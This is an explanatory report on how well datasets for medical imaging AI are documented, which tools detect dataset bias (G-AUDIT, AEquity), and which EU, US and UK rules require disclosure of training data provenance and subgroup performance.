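The best evidence on whether authors report such facts concerns CLAIM, the checklist for imaging AI studies. A 2025 umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) by Koçak and colleagues combined 33 reviews that had made 1,458 assessments of studies against the original 42-item version. Eighteen of the reviews gave the share of applicable items that studies reported, and the median was 66%. The team also examined 421 individual studies item by item. The median study reported 68% of applicable items, and about one in ten reported fewer than half.

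Fewer than half of the studies reported 11 of the items, and several of these matter for bias:

- how the authors handled missing data;
- how many patients they included and excluded at each stage;
- the demographic and clinical characteristics of the patients in each part of the data, such as the training and test sets;
- how precise the accuracy estimates are;
- which cases the model got wrong.

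A typical paper can follow two-thirds of the checklist and still omit the information a reader needs to judge whether the model works for everyone.

Studies published after the CLAIM checklist appeared in 2020 reported a larger share of the applicable items than earlier studies did. But that share has not risen since, and a before-and-after difference does not show that the checklist caused the improvement. Over the whole period, studies became less likely to explain their choice of reference standard or to report how much readers disagreed, possibly because more teams now download labels made by others.

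These percentages are approximate. Twenty-eight of the reviews used more than one reader, but only three measured how well the readers agreed. Koçak and colleagues also counted partly reported items as reported, so the 68% figure may be too high.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle and two similar sites. The documentation most often covered how to use the data, and very poorly covered how the data were created. The datasets were not chosen for medical use, but the VIDS audit of four imaging datasets also found provenance to be the weakest part. Dataset makers tend to leave out the facts about origin and labelling that would help most to explain a gap.

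### Reading and understanding them

The best-known experiment on whether datasheets change what developers notice is small and does not involve medical images. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine learning engineers and students a task with built-in ethical problems: planning face recognition software to identify thieves for a jewellery chain. About 89% of the photographs offered for training showed white people, and about 71% showed men. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet disclosing that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male. All participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they planned.

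Ten of the 11 participants who had a datasheet read at least part of it, although three first remarked on its length and looked at something else. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with 4 of the 12 without a datasheet. All four participants who suggested replacing the photographs altogether had a datasheet.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. With so few people, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in five. Boyd classified the remarks and could see from the recordings who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing. All 12 participants without a datasheet named a problem once Boyd interviewed them, so a few good questions from a colleague might work as well as a datasheet.

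Later work suggests that datasheets may help less in ordinary use. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Developers can also overlook existing documentation. German Credit is a dataset of loan applicants that researchers often use to test whether models treat men and women equally. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that its original description was wrong, and that one of its codes covers both women and single men. Yet according to *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), 10 of 22 publications that used the dataset reported extracting sex from it. These researchers specialise in fairness, so product teams are unlikely to be more careful.

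No similar experiment seems to exist with developers of medical imaging models. A datasheet for medical images also requires more specialised knowledge than one for photographs of faces. Most engineers can see that a set of photographs contains few women, but they may not realise that a label taken from a cancer register depends on how accurately someone matched names between records.

### Changing something

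A developer who understands a warning still has to decide what to do about it. Boyd's participants agreed that an unbalanced set of photographs was a problem but disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, others wanted the mix of the shop's customers or of the US population, and two wanted whatever mix made the software equally accurate for everyone. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but one of them rejected the idea because facial features differ too.

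A description of the data does not show how much a particular model's performance will differ between groups. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* compared two kinds of model in a simulation that included gender bias. With logistic regression, a simple formula that is easy to inspect, sensitivity differed between the sexes by 26 percentage points. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the difference was about 6 points and could have been due to chance.

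Developers therefore need a way to tell which recorded facts to investigate first. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed a method called G-AUDIT for this purpose. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) describes how it checks a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

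G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded fact about a patient or an image. The first, utility, measures how much the fact helps to predict the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here Y is the label, A is the recorded fact, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the fact is known. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin photographs taken with different cameras at two clinics, a general practice and a clinic for patients at high risk of skin cancer. If each clinic supplied 1,000 photographs, and 600 from the high-risk clinic and 200 from the general practice were malignant, the uncertainty about a random photograph's label would be 0.97 bits. Knowing the clinic would reduce it to 0.85, so the utility of the clinic would be 0.12. G-AUDIT then adjusts this figure for chance and rescales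 it so that 1 means the label can be predicted perfectly from the fact.

The other score, detectability, measures whether the fact can be predicted from the image alone. The software trains a network to do this and compares its predictions with the truth on images it has not seen. Where the disease affects how the image looks, the software trains separate networks for malignant and benign images. Otherwise, a network might predict that a patient is old merely by detecting a cancer that is common in old age.

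A fact with a high score on both measures is a possible shortcut. One that predicts the label but leaves no trace in the image cannot mislead a model that sees only images. Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images, with these results:

| Recorded fact | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
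| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and original size of the image ranked above every patient characteristic. Neither has anything to do with cancer, but they probably indicate the clinic or the camera. The networks could detect both even though the team had resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial mark to the images that predicted the label about as well as the year and size did, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and the label. The AUROC fell by about 0.2, which is a worst-case estimate rather than the loss expected in a real model.

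The score of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not help to predict malignancy in this dataset. A model trained on these images could still perform differently on dark and light skin. A group with very few images adds almost nothing to the score, so G-AUDIT can miss harm caused by having too few patients from that group.

G-AUDIT also depends on documentation, because it can test only what somebody recorded for each image. In ICT&health's example, one clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion, and a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. G-AUDIT can test for this only if someone has recorded which photographs contain a ruler. The ISIC records that the team analysed did not name the clinic or camera, so the audit could only point to proxies such as image size. The team also excluded every image with a missing value, so if one clinic often failed to record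 age, the audit would leave out most of its images.

High scores do not settle what to do, because a fact such as age may be a real risk factor for cancer and a useful clue. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave it to specialists to decide whether a fact is a flaw in the data. After that decision, the obstacles are often organisational. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners lacked incentives and time for documentation, that it fitted poorly into their daily work, and that people who noticed an ethical problem could not always act on it. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) is presented as the first known study to use datasheets as a source of engineering requirements, which suggests that few teams have a routine for changing a product in response to a disclosed limitation.

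### Helping the patients who were worse served

No published study seems to have compared how well imaging models built with and without good dataset documentation work for different groups of patients. Any claim that documentation does or does not make these models fairer is therefore an inference from the separate steps linking documentation to fairness.

The closest evidence is about developers using recorded attributes to change their training data. Gulamali and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a tool called AEquity on public chest X-rays. The tool estimates from a small sample how many images a model would need to learn a finding in each group. The team began with 1,024 X-rays, half from Black patients and half from White patients. They then built a training set of 30,000, using the estimates to decide whether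 to keep a mix of the groups or prioritize one of them.

With a standard network, ResNet-50, the AUROC gap between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The results with a larger network, a vision transformer, were much less impressive:

| Finding | Gap closed, ResNet-50 | AUROC gap before, larger network | AUROC gap after, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 91% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
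| Widened centre of the chest | 70% | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 49% | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| Consolidation | 29% | 0.053 | 0.051 |

The larger network ranked patients better overall, so a developer would probably choose it, but its widest gaps hardly changed. For a widened chest centre, the tool recommended keeping the natural mix of patients, so the training data did not change.

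The gap between groups can also narrow without any gain for the worse-served group. For atelectasis with ResNet-50, the AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.64 to 0.69. For consolidation, it fell from 0.65 to 0.61, and the gap narrowed only because the AUROC for White patients fell slightly more. Developers should therefore report each group's result as well as the difference.

The study shows that changing the data can help some patients, but only if their race is known. It does not show that a datasheet would prompt a developer to make the change. The test images came from the same data as the training images, and fairness corrections often fail at new hospitals. There is even less evidence about the effects on patients. According to BlackDoctor's *AI Medical Devices Are Moving Faster Than Clinical Validation*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only 3 of 1,357 AI devices cleared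 by the FDA had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### A well-documented dataset with unequal labels

It is hardest to make a model fairer through documentation when the labels accurately reflect unequal care. For example, a hypothetical hospital group releases chest X-rays labelled "lung cancer" if a biopsy confirmed the disease within a year. The dataset is very well documented. Every patient reported their own ethnicity, the records were linked without errors, and the makers disclose that patients in group B live further from a CT scanner and often cannot afford the follow-up. Many of these patients are diagnosed late, when the tumour is large and easy to see, and others are never diagnosed.

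| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have lung cancer | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed, so labelled "cancer" | 95 | 60 |
| Diagnosed cancers that the model flags | 81 | 57 |
| Undiagnosed cancers that the model flags | 4 of 5 | 16 of 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| True sensitivity | 85% | 73% |

The model seems to work better for group B, although it misses almost twice as many of that group's cancers. Equalising the measured figures would make the model less sensitive for group B and increase the harm. Adding more patients from group B would add 40 wrong labels for every 60 right ones. G-AUDIT would probably give ethnicity a utility close to zero. If each group has 10,000 patients, the recorded cancer rates are 0.95% and 0.6%, and knowing a patient's group barely helps to predict such a rare label.

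Better record-keeping would not recover the missing cancers, because nobody diagnosed them, whereas a cancer missed by linkage is still in a register and a more careful search may find it. To find the undiagnosed cancers, the hospital would have to offer CT scans to a random sample from both groups, regardless of their ability to pay, and test the model against the results. Having radiologists reread the X-rays would be cheaper but would still miss tumours that are hard to see on an X-ray.

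Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm used to identify patients who needed extra care predicted healthcare costs instead of illness. It predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients had historically received less care, so their costs understated their needs. Using AEquity, Gulamali and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the Black and White patients whom the cost label put at high risk. The difference was no longer significant when they used the number of active chronic conditions as the label. This label is also imperfect, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it.

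The healthcare data already contained a better label, whereas chest X-ray datasets often do not. Gulamali and colleagues did not test their X-rays for this kind of bias because they had no better labels to compare with. In the invented example, only the makers' statement about access would alert a developer, since every figure calculated from the dataset looks reassuring. The statement would justify not using the labels for group B, but it could not supply correct ones.

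### Objections and replies

Critics argue that documentation encourages box-ticking, in which authors report an item without giving it any thought. Complaints in the reviews that Koçak and colleagues examined included subjective judgements about whether authors had reported an item, and items that did not suit every kind of study. White, Yaxley and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent reporting is central to reproducible radiological AI research*, add that many radiology researchers fill in a checklist when the manuscript is nearly finished, by which time they have lost some of the detail. They recommend documenting methods from the start of the study. Winecoff and Bogen give another reason to start early. Writing the account can itself lead people to make different decisions, which is only possible while the work is still under way.

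The burden of documentation is a more serious objection for small hospitals. One with no data team may be unable to trace its old scanners, compare linked and unlinked patients, or check labels by subgroup. If full documentation were required for sharing data, such hospitals might stop contributing. Datasets would then come even more from large academic centres, which could make patients who are already scarce in the data even scarcer. Fairness checks also take work. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of two tools for planning end-of-life care, in which the team had to calculate sample sizes, collect clinicians' judgements and link them to patients' demographic records.

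Software can do some of the work of documenting data. *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for AI systems that write descriptions of models and datasets. Such a system can summarise existing papers and count the patients in each group, but it cannot report that a receptionist guessed patients' ethnicity unless someone recorded it. A better way to reduce the burden is to ask small hospitals for less documentation. One page on where the images came from, how staff selected patients, who recorded patients' attributes and how the images were labelled would cover the facts that public datasets most often lack. Developers with more money could then pay for the difficult checks.

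Authors also complain that reporting checklists overlap. A team that links mammograms to a cancer register, trains a model and tests its diagnoses could reasonably consult GUILD, STANDING Together, CLAIM and STARD-AI. White and colleagues argue that this overlap makes reporting harder for authors and reviewers, and makes it vary more between papers. They call for shared principles and for journals to apply their rules consistently. Dataset makers can avoid some of the repetition by publishing one good description of their dataset that later papers can cite.

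The strongest criticism of documentation is that disclosing a bias does not correct it. A company can state that its training data included few Asian women, sell the product anyway and leave hospitals to deal with the consequences. *Beyond ideals* argues that the medical AI industry needs to motivate people to act on its stated values of fairness and transparency. Defenders can reply that disclosure lets others act. A hospital can refuse the product or test it on its own patients first, and outside researchers can check for a gap in performance. But this works only if hospitals have the staff to run the tests and developers who disclose faults do not lose sales to those who keep quiet.

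## Which requirements are binding

A developer who discloses a fault can lose sales to one who keeps quiet, unless a rule requires both to disclose. Most of the standards described so far are not binding. Developers of imaging AI work under four kinds of rule, which differ in the consequences for ignoring them. Suppose a company trains a mammography product on the images in the invented Eastmoor example and does not disclose that linkage missed 3% of confirmed cancers in White women and 13% in Asian women.

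- Voluntary guidelines: GUILD covers the omission directly and STANDING Together covers it in general terms, but nobody enforces either. The company suffers only if a customer notices.
- Journal conditions: an editor can return the company's paper until it reports the figures. A company that doesn't publish avoids this, and journals that endorse a guideline do not always enforce it.
- Regulators' guidance: this explains what officials expect in an application. The company may meet the law in another way, but reviewers can ask for the missing information, which delays the product, or refuse the application.
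- Law: the company may not sell the product, may have to withdraw it, and may have to pay a fine.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for training data, which apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that consist of AI, or use it as a safety component, if device law requires an outside body to assess them. Most software that helps doctors diagnose disease from images meets these conditions.

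The requirements are in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text on the Commission's website. Providers, meaning the companies that put these systems on the market, have to manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the intended purpose. Among other things, they have to deal with:

- how they collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
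- how they prepared the data, including labelling, cleaning, "enrichment and aggregation";
- what they assume the data measure;
- biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them;
- gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to fill them.

Article 10 does not mention data linkage. A strict reading would still cover the Eastmoor labels, because joining mammograms to a cancer register counts as enrichment, and treating every woman without a register entry as healthy is an assumption about what the data measure. But a company could argue that writing "diagnoses from the regional cancer register" is enough to comply.

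Providers have to pay special attention to biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if a model misses cancers in one group of women, fewer of them have biopsies, and more of their images enter the next training set labelled "no cancer".

The datasets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out these qualifiers, but it is not legally binding. Where applicable, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom hospitals will use the system. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use as far as the system's purpose requires. A provider can meet these criteria by combining datasets, so a collection with few Asian women is acceptable if another dataset includes enough of them.

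There is no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" or for the acceptable share of wrong labels. Since more than half of the women whom linkage missed at Eastmoor had no health number, an authority could reasonably decide that the company should have looked for the missing health numbers, or that the hospital's records were the best available.

### Who has to comply, and who sees the answers

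The duty falls on the company that sells the product, not on the hospital or university that made the dataset. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A university can therefore release a dataset without describing its origin, and a company that later trains a product on it has to find out what it can about where the data came from. Companies may avoid poorly documented datasets as a result, which would give dataset makers a reason to document them better.

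The provider puts the information in its technical documentation, which the assessment body and the authorities can examine, but Article 10 does not require publication. Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation contains, including "datasheets" that describe the training data, their provenance, and how the provider selected and labelled them. Smaller companies may use a simplified version of the documentation. Hospitals receive only the instructions for use, which must include performance for specific groups and information about the data where appropriate.

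A provider that breaks these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Using ethnicity to look for bias

European data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of data, which companies may process only on specific legal grounds. Age and sex are not in this category. The AI Act supplies a ground for checking for bias, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers may use such data only if:

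1. other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
2. they limit reuse and apply strong security, including pseudonymisation;
3. they control and document access;
4. no other party receives or sees the data;
5. they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
6. their records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

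The new article extends the permission to hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems. A hospital could therefore compare a product's results for Asian and White women before relying on it, but the article does not require this.

The fourth and fifth conditions protect patients but make independent checks harder. A company that used this permission could not pass women's ethnicity data to an outside auditor, and after deleting the data it could not use them to test the next version of its model. It would have to rely on hospitals that already hold ethnicity data for their own purposes.

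### When Article 10 applies to medical devices

No medical device has to comply with Article 10 yet. Under the original AI Act, it would have applied to high-risk products covered by device law from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 August 2028. The permission to use sensitive data to look for bias took effect earlier, in summer 2026, so that providers can use it while they prepare.

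The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, including one on dataset quality and governance and one on managing bias. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, also lists these two as unfinished. Until they are published, companies have to interpret Article 10 for themselves.

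Products already on the market are largely exempt. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a product before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A mammography model with undocumented training data could stay on sale if it launched in July 2028, but not if it launched that September. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid major improvements afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline of 2 August 2030, which could matter for products sold to public hospitals if these count as public authorities.

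The same regulation lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those in Article 10, where device law already gives at least equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. European device law requires clinical evidence that a product works but has no detailed rules on the origin and labelling of training data, so the case for limiting Article 10 on this ground looks weak.

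A larger change may come from the reform of device law. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the rules on medical devices (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, but it is not yet law.

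The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's product list, where Article 10 does not apply directly. It also ordered the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If lawmakers moved medical devices there without a similar order, Article 10 might never apply to most imaging AI.

### The European Health Data Space

Article 10 applies to companies that sell AI, while the European Union's Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, applies to the organisations that hold the data. Under the regulation, public offices called health data access bodies decide on applications from researchers and companies to reuse health records, images and registers. Users work with the data in a secure computing environment and may download only results that contain no personal data.

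According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*, the regulation entered into force on 25 March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027, with a further part applying from 26 March 2029. Most of the rules on reusing data apply from the 2029 date.

Two articles concern documentation. Under Article 77, access bodies have to publish a machine-readable catalogue that describes the source, scope, main characteristics and nature of each dataset. Article 78 creates a data quality and utility label, which the data holder applies. The label is optional for most datasets but compulsory for those collected and processed with public funding, which should include many hospital and university collections. Where applicable, it covers:

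- documentation, including the source of the data;
- technical quality, such as completeness, accuracy and uniqueness;
- quality management, including examination for bias;
- coverage, including the population, how representative the sample is and how long a person appears in the data on average;
- access, such as the time between collection and inclusion;
- modifications, meaning data that the holder merged or added, "including links with other datasets".

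The Commission's 2022 proposal called the last element "data enrichments" (*Article 56, Data quality and utility label*). The final regulation replaced this with "data modifications", but people still use the older term. The *Draft guideline for data enrichment* (2026) from TEHDAS2, a joint project of European countries preparing for the new system, is meant to clarify the concept.

This is the only binding European rule described here that mentions links between datasets, but it requires little information about them. A holder could state that it had linked its mammograms to a cancer register without mentioning missed matches. The average time a person appears in the data is useful to know, because a dataset that follows women for six months will miss most interval cancers.

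The label may also not cover linkage done later. If a company has permission to use a hospital's scans and a regional register, and the access body joins them for its project, neither label would show how many patients the linkage missed, because the hospital and the register each labelled their data before the join. The company would have to ask the access body.

The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the minimum contents of dataset descriptions and the label's technical specifications, and it must take Article 10 of the AI Act into account for the label. An EU-funded project, described in CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*, is developing the label. If the Commission included the share of each group's known cases that linkage found, companies could reuse the figure under Article 10.

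An access body must revoke a dataset's label if it finds that the dataset doesn't meet the quality requirements. The regulation also helps a little with provenance. Access bodies must delete a user's dataset within six months of the permit's expiry, but if the user asks, they may keep the formula for creating it so that someone could later rebuild the dataset and check a result.

### The United States

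American companies need the FDA's permission to sell most imaging AI. They usually get it through a process called 510(k), in which they show that a product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The law requires this evidence but does not list what a company must disclose about its training data.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what to include in an application. It recommends that companies explain how they collected the training and test data, how they kept the two sets separate, and how well the patients in the data represent those the product will be used on. It also recommends that they explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is, and that they report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The draft includes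 an example of a model card, a short public description of a model, but does not require one.

FDA guidance is not binding, whether draft or final. A company may use another approach that satisfies the law, but reviewers can put its application on hold until it supplies any important information they think is missing. Many companies will therefore treat the recommendations as requirements. The draft has no separate recommendation on linkage errors, so a reviewer would have to think to ask about them as part of the uncertainty in the reference standard.

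The FDA may also know much more than the public does. Companies that use the 510(k) process either write a public summary or promise to supply safety information on request. If the application relies on clinical tests, regulations require the summary to describe the subjects where applicable, but the description can be very brief.

### What FDA summaries disclose

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), John Lin and colleagues examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of these summaries, 95.5% gave no demographic information about patients, 53.3% did not give the size of the training set, and 46.7% did not describe the study design.

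Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reached a similar result in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024). Among the summaries for 692 devices, only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report the patients' ages. The two reviews covered almost the same devices, so their agreement supports the accuracy of the counts but is not independent evidence about the market. Both also include products from the 1990s, long before summaries were expected to include such details.

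*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 points about the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by an average of 0.88 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles on good machine learning practice in 2021. The improvement is small, and the principles may not have caused it.

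These figures measure public disclosure, not how often companies collected patients' demographics or gave them to the FDA. A company may have tested its product carefully even if the summary has no subgroup results, but a hospital choosing a product cannot tell this from the summary. Public information was also scarce in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products sold there, and the median product met 29% of the criteria.

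### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a device to be safe and to perform as the manufacturer intends. They apply to AI software that diagnoses disease but have no counterpart to Article 10 of the EU AI Act. Manufacturers must also monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, under stricter rules that took effect in June 2025. Monitoring and reporting could reveal a systematic failure in one group of patients, but only if someone compares the groups.

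Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), was one of the three agencies behind the 2021 principles, under which the data should represent the intended patients and the training and test sets should be independent of each other. Like the FDA's guidance, these principles are not binding. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Britain accepts many devices approved under EU law, so Article 10 may affect British hospitals indirectly.

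### Legal duties and voluntary items compared

The table compares the two voluntary standards with the two EU laws and the FDA's draft guidance. Neither EU law applies in full yet, and the label is compulsory only for publicly funded datasets.

| | GUILD and STANDING Together (voluntary) | AI Act, Article 10 (law, from August 2028 for devices) | EU data quality label (law, mostly from 2029) | FDA draft guidance (not binding) |
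|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Setting, reason for choosing it, sampling rule, people in each source | Collection processes, origin, original purpose of personal data | Source, period and population covered | How the company collected the data, and whether they represent the intended patients |
| Linkage method | Identifying details, cleaning, matching rules | Not named; "enrichment" comes closest | Whether there are links with other datasets | No separate item |
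| Linkage error by group | Error rates, with separate figures for groups at risk | Not named; part of examination for bias on a strict reading | Not named; accuracy and bias examination come closest | No separate item |
| Attributes | Groups included and missing, and how the makers obtained each attribute | Suitable data for the intended groups, where applicable | How representative the sample is, where applicable | Patients' characteristics and results by subgroup |
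| Labels | Who chose them, how, and which are at risk of bias | Labelling, and assumptions about what the data measure | No separate element; accuracy comes closest | How the company established the reference standard, and its uncertainty |

The laws are strongest on where the data came from and weakest on linkage error by group, which only the voluntary standards cover in detail. In late 2026, a company can therefore sell a product trained on linked labels in all three markets without publishing how many cases the linkage missed in any group.

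### Should disclosure be mandatory?

One argument for mandatory disclosure is that most public summaries still omit patients' demographics after years of voluntary reporting. Another is that hospitals often cannot get the missing information by testing the product themselves. The earlier calculation required 140 ill patients per group, so a service where 1% of women have cancer would have to screen about 14,000 women from each ethnic group, and many serve far fewer. A company that pools data from many hospitals can measure the gap between groups more easily.

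A legal duty that applies before a product is sold would also give companies a reason to ask about sampling and linkage while someone can still find the answers.

Companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which is a fair reason to keep confidential the details that could help a competitor, such as a list of partner hospitals or a full account of how a company chose and cleaned its images. But the age and ethnicity of the test patients, the source of the labels and the share of cancers that linkage missed would not let a competitor rebuild the model, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them. The AI Act already separates the full documentation, which authorities can see, from the shorter instructions that customers receive.

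Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing exact counts for small groups, because small counts can help to identify people. The company could publish a range or combine counts from several years, and give the exact counts to the regulator.

Industry groups also object to duplicate requirements. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a company making AI software to detect cancer already has to prove clinical validity and monitor its product under device law, and that a separate AI assessment would add no meaningful safety check. After the Council of the EU insisted on keeping both sets of requirements, the association described reform of device law as the way to resolve the matter in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, takes the opposite side and warns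 in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act.

Both associations have a financial interest, since MedTech Europe's members pay for the assessments and inspection bodies earn money from them. Clinical validity checks and monitoring after sale do not cover the origin of the training data or errors in the labels, and a product can pass a clinical test whose labels have the same faults as its training data. MedTech Europe is right that two procedures can check the same thing twice, and one would be enough if it included the data requirements of Article 10. That procedure could go further by requiring linkage error rates for each group.
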